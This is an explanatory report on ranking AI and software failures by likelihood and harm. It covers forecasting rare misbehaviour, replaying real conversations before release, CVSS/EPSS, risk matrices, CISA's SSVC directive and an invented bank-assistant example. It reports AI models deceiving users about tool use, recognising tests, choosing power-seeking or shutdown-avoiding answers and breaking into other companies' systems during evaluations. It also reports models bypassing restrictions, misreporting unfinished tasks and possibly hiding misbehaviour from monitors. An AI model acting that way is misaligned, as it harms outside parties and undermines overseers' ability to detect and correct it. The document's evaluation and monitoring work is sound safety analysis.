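The researchers fit C and k to the ten riskiest queries in the test, then use the formula to estimate the riskiest query in a much larger set. Here is an invented example in which the first two rows come from a test:

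| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% (forecast) |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the probability shrinks by a quarter. The forecast probabilities also combine to give the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers every query once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky.

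Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten, was too low 72% of the time. Some of the Jones forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten, so the average error for the riskiest query was a factor of about 50. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

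The researchers also studied misaligned actions that need no attacker. They generated 100,000 system prompts that assigned Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They wanted to predict the highest probability of a misaligned choice under any of the prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when none of the prompts in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when developers most need a forecast. Estimates of how many system prompts would lead to a misaligned choice were off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

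An error of that size still lets a team distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations from one that occurs once in ten million, but it is too large for ranking two behaviours with similar rates. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as real ones. The largest experiments extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 or less, while going from a 1,000-query test to ten million conversations a day requires a factor of 10,000. A model that picks a power-seeking answer in a quiz also may not act that way when it has real tools.

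### Tests built from real conversations

One way to get the right mix of queries is to take them from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies was the forecast of the model's rate after release, which the same grader later measured.

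This method combines the first two parts of the product formula. Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, the rate of bad replies already reflects how often the triggering situations occur. The team also does not have to think of those situations in advance. GPT-5.1 habitually used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues found that replaying conversations would have revealed this "calculator hacking" before release.

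When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For harmful content, OpenAI also compared the method with its usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of 92% of the large changes, while the difficult prompts did so for 54%, barely better than chance.

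Predicting the actual rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming each rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall as replaying conversations. Replaying was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. A deployer with good monitoring can therefore use last month's rate as a first estimate and save the more expensive replay test for a new model or a major change to the product.

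The worst forecast was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The test predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. At ten million replies a day, that is the difference between 170 cases and 3,520. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test system and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

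Replaying conversations also misses very rare failures. One that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The researchers searched a sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none, but they designed the search to detect only those that occurred at least three times in 100,000 replies. At ten million replies a day, a behaviour just below that threshold could occur nearly 300 times.

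Companies without OpenAI's logs can replay public conversations to make these forecasts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A deployer's own logs are likely to work better than public chats, especially if its customers use the model for something unusual.

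### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. To see how easy this is to recognise, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests, and wrongly labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real ones.

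The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how someone would check or score its work. They found these signs in 62% to 76% of samples from conventional alignment tests, but in 0.12% of real conversations. A low rate of misbehaviour in those tests is therefore weak evidence that the model rarely misbehaves in real conversations.

Agents are harder to test realistically because they act on files and services that change. An unreleased model cannot safely repeat a user's task on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave the imitating model the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then judged which of two sessions was real. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked the extra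 material, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all of it.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) takes a related approach for coding agents. The researchers took the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, had an AI auditor re-create the rest, and compared the result with the original. Because the task is the same in both, the comparison shows whether the surroundings look realistic.

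Models can also mistake real systems for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, during a hacking evaluation. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the evidence plainer, the model still took offensive actions. Developers therefore cannot assume that behaviour will be confined to tests because it depends on the model believing it is in one.

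### The break-in at Hugging Face

During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that OpenAI called it a "significant security incident". The models were trying to cheat on the evaluation, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), and no attacker had told them to break in.

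OpenAI's agents had the skill and access to reach another company's systems, and they worked at a scale that no human intruder could match. Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free* includes Hugging Face's account of thousands of small automated decisions over about two and a half days. A coding assistant that edits its tests shows much the same tendency, but a programmer can usually undo the damage in minutes.

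The number of agents matters even if each one rarely misbehaves. If each of 1,200 independent agents had a 0.1% chance of starting an attack, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one did. If agents can influence each other, one agent's misbehaviour can also spread to hundreds. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluation group METR (August 2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack it investigated.

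OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), so the incident does not show how often the models would do this for ordinary customers. But an internal evaluation is also a deployment, with its own tools and permissions, so a developer should rank failures there too. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, argues that every company should rethink how it secures AI agents.

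Anthropic found similar cases when it checked its own records. In one, a model stole several hundred rows of data from a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models, but these models had internet access that it did not expect. A ranking that assumed the models were isolated would have placed these failures too low.

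### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies similar reasoning to catastrophic harm. It considers two of the company's most capable models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2, and eight ways their misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as the models sabotaging safety research or copying themselves to outside computers. It leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code.

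Anthropic calls misalignment "known" if it has reason to think that it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if its trigger is narrow enough for training and evaluation to miss. For each kind, Anthropic estimates risk as:

Risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of harm not prevented

The ratings are words, not numbers:

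| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic also separates internal use by its own staff and systems from external use by customers. It considers catastrophe from external use less likely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the company expects customers to use these models less, and more conservatively. That is plausible for Model 2, which the company does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A deployer with millions of customers may find that its own failures are more likely in external use.

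The argument for most internal threats with reversible damage is that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe. Many of those attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors its models, so the company would probably notice at least one and step in. If a model needs 20 attempts and each has an independent 10% chance of being detected, there is an 88% chance that at least one is detected. But if the model misbehaves only where it isn't monitored, 20 attempts are no easier to detect than one. Irreversible harm needs a separate argument because detecting it afterwards may be too late.

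The case therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour. If they were good at it, a lack of detected misbehaviour would be weak evidence that misbehaviour is rare. The evidence for the claim comes largely from tests in which models were poor at skills such as reasoning without leaving traces and disguising their actions. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may be better at hiding misbehaviour than it believes.

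The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice misaligned behaviour, because it found the break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. US Rep. Casar's office made the same criticism in a letter to Anthropic, noting that an incident from April had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found another from January, at least six months after it happened. These incidents occurred in evaluations run with a partner, so they do not directly measure how well Anthropic monitors its staff's use of the models, but they do show that large failures can sit unnoticed in the records for months if nobody searches for them.

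The rating for context-dependent misalignment depends even more on judgment. Anthropic bases it partly on experience with earlier models and partly on the many steps a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe. As thezvi points out, the context that triggers misbehaviour could be the model's confidence that it is not in a test, in which case more testing would do little to reveal it. It is also hard to check that the eight pathways are sufficient, because that depends on Anthropic having thought of the important ones.

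Even the low rating for known misalignment was provisional. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed transcripts from a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The report's individual claims supported a "very low" overall risk rating, but Anthropic chose "low" because of the uncertainty. Axios reports that this rating was higher than the one in the previous report and that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

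METR reviewed this part of the risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the argument but did not independently inspect the evidence. The report's separation of chance, harm and prevention is useful to deployers, but its "low" rating does not carry over to them because it covers only catastrophic harm from particular models. A company could lose a customer database without coming near Anthropic's threshold.

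### The triage load

Finding misaligned behaviour in real records can take a lot of work. After discovering the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but no others of similar or greater severity.

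That is one serious incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. People reviewing the flagged transcripts at one a minute would have needed about 77 working years, so Anthropic had to use a model to review the behaviour of its own models. This is practical, but the reviewing model could miss failures that it shares. A quicker search in July had missed the transcripts containing the January incident. Even the larger search covered only signs of internet access, so it did not count every kind of misbehaviour.

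Less serious cases also need attention. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four further groups of actions, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to get data that required a fee. Anthropic ranked these well below the break-ins and found they had minimal real-world effect.

A team with too many alerts can start with those where the model could change live systems, reach private data or contact outsiders, and check what the model actually did in each. It can then group the rest by behaviour and review a random sample from each group. These samples let the team estimate the misbehaviour rate for the product formula, and they may reveal a dangerous behaviour that the team first ranked too low. An attempt that failed only because the model lacked permission should stay on the list,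 since the next product that uses the model may grant it.

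## Combining likelihood and harm into an order of work

After estimating how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, a team must combine the estimates into one ranked list. Some teams multiply a likelihood score by a harm score. Others follow a decision tree that assigns each failure a deadline, or calculate expected loss, which is the expected number of harmful events in a period multiplied by the harm of each. These methods can put the same failures in very different orders.

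### Multiplying CVSS by EPSS

A security team can look up a severity score (CVSS) and a probability of exploitation (EPSS) for almost any published software flaw. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), who created EPSS, advised from the start against multiplying the two to measure risk. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, they call the calculation faulty because CVSS is an ordinal scale, which ranks flaws without measuring how far apart they are. A flaw that scores 8 is more severe than one that scores 4, but it may do twice as much damage or a thousand times as much.

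If flaws are ranked by severity multiplied by probability of exploitation, the order can depend on how the designers of the severity scale spaced its numbers. Suppose flaw X has a severity of 9 and a 10% probability of exploitation, while flaw Y has a severity of 5 and a probability of 20%. The products are 0.9 and 1.0, so Y comes first. If the designers had used a scale from 0 to 100 and given X a 90 and Y a 30, X would still be the more severe flaw, but the products would be 9 and 6, so X would come first.

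CERT/CC makes the same objection to CVSS itself, since its formula does arithmetic on answers such as "low" and "high" that are only rankings.

Multiplication also gives severity very little influence. The probabilities in the 2019 study ran from 0.03% to 92.1%, a factor of about 3,000, while CVSS scores between 4 and 10 differ by a factor of 2.5 at most. Multiplying the two gives 0.14 for the zlib flaw and 4.98 for the Confluence flaw. This correctly ranks the Confluence flaw, which criminals use, above the zlib flaw, but EPSS alone gives the same order.

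The method does worst with damage that is rare and very large. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that hackers attacked in 2015. Flaws in substation equipment get very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money from them. Even with the maximum severity score of 10, such a flaw ranks below an ordinary one that criminals exploit every week. Hellsten and colleagues still suggest two combined scores, one of them a weighted composite, because they found that the existing systems disagree and measure different things. A composite may be convenient, but someone has to choose the weights, and the result is not in units that anyone can compare with actual losses.

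Jacobs and colleagues prefer to keep the scores for likelihood and harm separate. A team would fix flaws that are high on both first, put off those that are low on both, and use its knowledge of its own systems to decide about the rest. Martinuz and Ceravolo compared CVSS and EPSS scores for 38,368 flaws from 2025. Only 268 flaws were in the top 5% on both scores, and they included two of the 40 that CISA later added to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Another 3,302 were in the top 5% on one score, and they included 17 of the 40. So 17 of the 19 exploited flaws that either score placed in its top 5% were in the group that needs human judgement.

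### Why risk matrices can rank worse than chance

Many organisations combine likelihood and harm in a risk matrix, a grid with frequency on one side and severity on the other. Each box has a colour, typically green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Users don't explicitly multiply frequency by severity, but they normally assume that red risks are larger than yellow ones and yellow ones larger than green.

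*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. When more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can do worse than chance at ranking them.

A grid with four boxes is enough to show how. Let frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5, and let risk be frequency times severity. A hazard that is low on both is green, and one that is high on only one is yellow. Now suppose that every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity:

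| Severity | Frequency | Colour | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Yellow | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Green | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Green | 0.141 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Yellow | 0.090 |

Every green hazard on this line has a higher risk than every yellow one. A team that addressed yellow hazards before green ones would put every yellow-green pair in the wrong order, while a team that chose its order at random would get about half of those pairs right.

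This happens because hazards with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a higher frequency makes up for a lower severity. The edges of the boxes are horizontal and vertical, so the curve cuts through boxes of different colours. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through Cox's proof that only one way of colouring a three-by-three grid with three colours meets a few modest requirements, such as that every red risk should exceed every green one. In that colouring, the whole row for the lowest frequency is green, however severe the hazard, so a team that used it would give its lowest priority to any catastrophe it considered very unlikely.

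A risk matrix may still rank real hazards correctly when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, the condition Cox warned about. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested this in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, using 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The correlation was −0.81, yet every infection the matrix rated medium carried more risk than every infection it rated low. The matrix made errors only after the researchers added invented cases that fitted the trend in the data. They conclude that matrices can inform decisions but should not determine them.

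Their matrix was less useful for comparing infections of the same colour, since those marked green differed in risk by a factor of 1,000. The matrix's frequency bands were logarithmic, each covering frequencies about ten times as high as the one before, which suits hazards that range from trivial to fatal. But when the bands on both axes each span a factor of ten, two hazards in the same box can differ in risk by a factor of nearly 100.

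### Decisions instead of scores

SSVC, the decision tree that Koscinski and colleagues compared with CVSS and EPSS, produces an action instead of a score. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, and CISA developed its own version in 2020, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* argues that numbers are useful when people have data and agree on how to measure, but that neither condition yet holds for software flaws. Its example is a CVSS score of 8.9, just below the "critical" threshold of 9. CVSS scores are meant to be accurate to within half a point, so a flaw scored 8.9 has about a 40% chance of actually being critical. A patching policy that treats 8.9 and 9.0 differently is therefore mostly responding to measurement error.

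Organisations use different trees because they make different decisions. A software company decides whether to write a patch, while its customers decide whether to install it. Customers commonly consider exploitation, exposure, how much control an attacker would gain, and the effect on safety or the organisation's work. The least urgent action is often "defer", which CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* defines as "do not act at present". Many organisations will want to fix deferred flaws eventually, perhaps within 90 days.

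A tree has some of the same limitations as a matrix. It puts many different flaws into a few categories, and someone has to choose the category for each combination of answers. Its advantage is that people can see and dispute that choice. If an engineer asks why one flaw has to be fixed by Friday and another can wait, the team can point to the answer that differed.

### CISA's June 2026 directive

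CISA's rules for US federal agencies have moved from ranking flaws by severity towards decisions of this kind. A 2019 directive set deadlines for fixing flaws with high and critical CVSS scores. In 2021 CISA added a requirement to fix known exploited flaws. On 10 June 2026 it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which it says harmonises and improves the two earlier directives (CISA, 2026).

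The deadlines in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) depend on exposure to the internet, KEV status, whether the attack can be automated and how much control an attacker would gain. Control also counts as total if the attack would reveal everything on the system. The directive says that CISA publishes the last three facts for every CVE, so each organisation has to work out only the exposure of its own systems.

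CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations, which fit into eight rows:

| Exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Not in KEV | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and investigate |
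| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and investigate |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and investigate |

"Investigate" means looking for signs that someone has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the flaw can wait until the system's next major upgrade or rebuild, with no fixed date. This applies even to a flaw that would give an attacker total control, as long as it is not exposed, automatable or in KEV. A KEV listing always creates a deadline, whatever the flaw's severity.

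Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that an agency can get more time by changing the facts that determine the deadline, for example by taking a system off the internet. Doing so extends the deadline from three days to 60 for an automatable flaw that gives total control and is not in KEV.

At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Deferring the 60% is supposed to free enough time for the 1%. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. His doubt is supported by data from 2025, when organisations took a median of 43 days to fully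 fix a KEV flaw and fully fixed only 26% of them. Agencies have to start following the new deadlines on 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet.

Unlike many SSVC trees, the directive does not take into account what the affected system does. Total control of a server that publishes the canteen menu gets the same deadline as total control of one that pays benefits. This keeps the rule simple enough for every agency, but a company ranking its own failures usually knows what each affected system does and can include that in the ranking.

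### Six failures in a bank's AI assistant

Expected loss takes more work than a tree because it requires an estimate of how often each harm will occur and how much each event will cost. Suppose a bank has an assistant that answers customers, reads the documents they upload, checks identity papers and carries out office tasks. Its team knows of six failures, and all the numbers here are invented:

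| Failure | Harmful events a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Jailbreak that gives catastrophic help, such as with a biological weapon | 0.001 | $500 million | $500,000 |
| B. Prompt injection that leaks customers' files | 0.3 | $2 million | $600,000 |
| C. Leaked system prompt | 0.9 | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| D. Altered image that fools the document check | 0.01 | $1 million | $10,000 |
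| E. Agreeing with customers' false claims about fees | 400 | $50 | $20,000 |
| F. Reporting tasks as finished when they are not | 5 | $40,000 | $200,000 |

The frequencies are counts of harmful events. Hundreds of people might try to jailbreak the assistant in a year, but A's frequency includes only the cases that lead to a catastrophe. It should also exclude any catastrophe that the attacker could have caused just as easily with other tools. The $500 million has to include harm to the public. If the bank counted only its own legal costs, A could fall far down the list even though the danger had not changed.

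Ranking the failures by severity, by frequency and by expected loss gives three different orders. The last column shows how much of the total expected loss the bank would remove by completely fixing the first three failures on each list.

| Ranking | Order | Loss removed by the first three repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A, B, D, F, C, E | 83% |
| Frequency | E, F, C, B, D, A | 17% |
| Expected loss | B, A, F, E, D, C | 97% |

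Ranking by severity works fairly well here because it puts A and B at the top. Its main flaw is that it puts D ahead of F, even though F costs the bank 20 times as much in an average year. Ranking by frequency works poorly because the most common failure, E, costs only $50 each time.

Multiplying frequency by a severity score would rank the failures no better than frequency alone. Suppose the team rated severity from 0 to 10 and gave A a 10, B an 8, D a 7, F a 5, C a 3 and E a 1. The products would fall in the same order as the frequencies, with the catastrophe last, because the losses differ by a factor of ten million and a ten-point scale cannot represent that range.

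A four-box matrix would not help either. If the bank set the thresholds at $100,000 and one event every two years, each failure would be high on one axis and low on the other. All six would be yellow, although their expected losses range from $4,500 to $600,000.

The bank can obtain most of these numbers. It can count mistaken refunds in its accounts, compare task reports with system logs, and estimate B from test injections and the assistant's deployment conditions.

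*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers one way to estimate the risk of cyberattacks that use AI. The researchers divide the danger into attack scenarios and first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts how evidence such as a model's benchmark scores should change each part of the estimate, including the number of attacks, how often they succeed and how valuable the victims are. This makes the assumptions visible, but the result still depends on expert opinion about events that may never have happened.

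### Catastrophic harm without precedent

The bank's ranking changes if its estimate for A is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction:

| Frequency of A | Expected loss a year | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $50,000 | Third, after B and F |
| 0.001 | $500,000 | Second, after B |
| 0.01 | $5 million | First |

A moves above B if its frequency rises to 0.0012 per year, and below F if it drops to 0.0004. To be sure of A's position, the bank would have to distinguish an event that happens once in 830 years from one that happens once in 2,500.

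No bank has the records to do that. By the rule FAR.AI applied when none of its 1,000 random jailbreaks worked, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only frequencies above about 0.3 a year. Even if 100 similar banks pooled ten years of records and found no catastrophe, the upper limit would be 0.003 a year, which is still high enough to put A first. The models would also have changed many times in those ten years, so the early records would be weak evidence of the current danger.

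Attackers can also respond to the ranking. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism because terrorists research their options before they choose one. Similarly, a jailbreak may become more attractive to attackers if companies leave it unrepaired because they consider its use unlikely.

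Critics of likelihood-based ranking can argue that a team should not wait for a better estimate of how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is, because the estimate may never improve and the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself. This is a serious problem for any method that borrows from software security, where CISA can add a flaw to its catalogue after the first attacks and still protect most organisations from later ones.

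If the bank considers 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 equally likely, it should calculate expected loss from their average, 0.0037, not the middle value. That gives an expected loss of $1.85 million and puts A first. Uncertainty of this kind usually raises the expected loss, because the high estimates add much more than the low ones subtract. But the average depends almost entirely on the highest value, which the bank knows least about.

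Under **a severity floor**, the bank would act on any failure that could plausibly cause more than, say, $100 million in harm, without estimating its likelihood. Too many failures may qualify. Someone could argue that a leaked system prompt might help a thief, whose theft might cause a panic that might bring down the bank. Anthropic's rule that assessors may raise a jailbreak's severity level but not lower it carries a similar risk of putting too many cases in the highest levels. The bank could require a specific and credible path to the harm, but deciding what is credible would again require judging likelihood.

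**Worst-case bounds** apply the same calculation to the highest plausible frequency for each failure. A would then count as $5 million. The drawback is that a failure can rank higher just because the team knows less about it. If nobody had measured how often altered images fool the document check, the team might be unable to rule out one success a year, and D would count as $1 million. F, which the team has measured carefully, might have an upper limit of ten events and count as $400,000, although its expected loss is 20 times that of D. Worst-case bounds are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than what to repair.

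**Reserving a share of effort** limits the harm from a wrong estimate. The bank might spend 20% of a $500,000 repair budget on possible catastrophes and the rest in order of expected loss. But if A's true frequency is 0.0001, the $100,000 reserve can prevent at most $50,000 of expected harm a year, while other repairs wait. If the true frequency is 0.01, the reserve may be far too small. The bank can't tell from the data whether the share should be 5% or 50%.

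A floor makes the most sense for the bank, which has only one such failure and can probably contain it with few resources. A company that develops general-purpose models may know of hundreds of jailbreaks that could lead to catastrophe. It could not treat them all as emergencies, so it would need a reserved share and a way to rank the failures within it. The objection justifies acting before the estimates settle, but it does not determine how many resources to commit.

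### Adapting the decision tree to AI failures

A team often has to respond to a new failure before it can estimate the expected loss. CISA's SSVC decision tree is a good starting point because it needs only facts a team can establish in an afternoon. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* advises organisations to keep SSVC's questions and definitions unchanged and customise other parts of the tree. AI failures still need some new definitions, because few of them can enter KEV and a misaligned model has no attacker.

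The bank could begin with the size of the harm. If a single event could be catastrophic, and the failure gives people or the model an ability they would not otherwise have, the team contains it within three days. This is the severity floor. If a typical event would cost less than a set amount, such as $10,000, the failure waits for the next scheduled update. For everything in between, the team asks three questions:

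- Has anyone exploited the failure, or has it caused harm in ordinary use?
- Can outsiders trigger it, or does ordinary use trigger it?
- Can it happen many times without a person approving each step?

The deadlines below are the ones that CISA's tree gives to flaws that allow total control:

| Outsiders or ordinary use can trigger it | Can happen many times without approval | No harm seen | Harm seen |
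|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and search the logs |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days and search the logs |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 3 days and search the logs |
| No | No | Next update | 14 days |

A goes straight to the three-day group because of the floor. B also gets three days, even if nobody has exploited it, because strangers can upload documents and a script can upload thousands. F has already caused harm in ordinary use, so the bank has three days to contain it and should also check old task reports. D gets 14 days if each attempt needs its own altered image and a new account application. C and E wait for the next update.

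This order matches the order by expected loss except that D comes before E, and the team did not have to estimate any frequencies. A tree based on single events can miss small harms that add up, so the team should calculate expected loss for the failures in the last group and move up any with a large yearly total. It can use the same calculation to order failures that share a deadline.

Two of CISA's definitions need care. CERT/CC rates a flaw's impact as "partial" if the flaw gives an attacker only a low random chance of total control. With a language model, a low chance on each attempt can become a high one over repeated attempts, so the team should judge the harm after as many attempts as the product allows. Automation is also easy to underestimate, because almost anyone can write a script that sends prompts. A sensible default is to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless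 there is evidence that they can't. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, tells providers to make the same assumption.

The deadlines should apply to containment, because nobody can retrain and test a large model in three days. The bank can stop the assistant from sending files, pass identity checks to staff or switch off a feature while it works on a lasting repair. Under FedRAMP's similar approach to software, a provider may not have to fully repair a flaw if it has made sure that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet.

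### Adding the cost of repair

Neither a deadline nor an expected loss takes account of what a repair costs. Jacobs and colleagues left this out of EPSS because it differs from one company to the next, but each company can estimate it for itself. A repair is worth making if it prevents more loss than it costs. When the budget is too small for every worthwhile repair, the bank should generally start with those that prevent the most loss per dollar. Here are some invented estimates for the six failures:

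| Failure and repair | Cost a year | Loss prevented a year | Prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. Ask a person before sending files | $50,000 | $540,000 | $10.80 |
| F. Check task reports against system logs | $20,000 | $180,000 | $9.00 |
| C. Remove sensitive details from the system prompt | $500 | $4,000 | $8.00 |
| E. Take answers about fees from the official price list | $2,000 | $15,000 | $7.50 |
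| A. Block questions about weapons | $50,000 | $300,000 | $6.00 |
| D. Have staff check every image | $60,000 | $5,000 | $0.08 |

The leaked system prompt was last by expected loss but is third here, because an engineer can fix it in a few hours. The staff check for D costs 12 times as much as it saves. Unless the law requires that check, the bank should look for a cheaper repair, such as sending staff only the images that the model is unsure about. A is fifth, so a bank with only $75,000 to spend would not fix A if it used this column alone. With a severity floor, the bank would pay for A's repair first.

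For filters, the cost has to include the harmless requests they refuse:

Cost of refusals = harmless requests × share refused × cost of each refusal

Suppose the assistant gets 5 million harmless requests a year, and each refusal costs the bank $10 because the customer phones staff instead. The filter in the table covers only questions about weapons, which bank customers rarely ask. It refuses 0.01% of harmless requests, or 500 a year, which costs $5,000. The other $45,000 of the filter's cost is for running it. A broader filter that blocks anything suspicious might refuse 0.2%, or 10,000 requests a year, which would cost $100,000, and it might cost another $100,000 to run.

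If the narrow filter stops 60% of the expected harm from A and the broad one stops 80%, then at a frequency of 0.001 the broad filter prevents another $100,000 of loss but costs another $150,000, so the bank should choose the narrow one. At 0.01, the extra protection is worth $1 million, and the bank should choose the broad one. At 0.0001, even the narrow filter costs about $20,000 a year more than it saves on average. The bank would be paying that amount for protection against the possibility that its estimate is too low.

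## Testing the ranking and keeping it current

A team can check its ranking with a back-test. It saves a dated copy, waits a fixed period, and compares the copy with the failures that attackers exploited or that caused harm in ordinary use during that time. Nobody should change the saved copy, because a score that someone raised after hearing of an attack would look like a successful forecast.

### Freezing a ranking and waiting

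Suppose a team ranks 200 failures and marks the top 40 for repair. Before it repairs any of them, attackers exploit ten of the 200, including six of the top 40. The ranking's coverage is six out of ten, or 60%, and its efficiency is six out of 40, or 15%. A random choice of 40 failures would include six or more of the ten only about once in 200 tries, so the ranking is very probably better than chance. How much better is unclear, because six out of ten is consistent with long-run coverage anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

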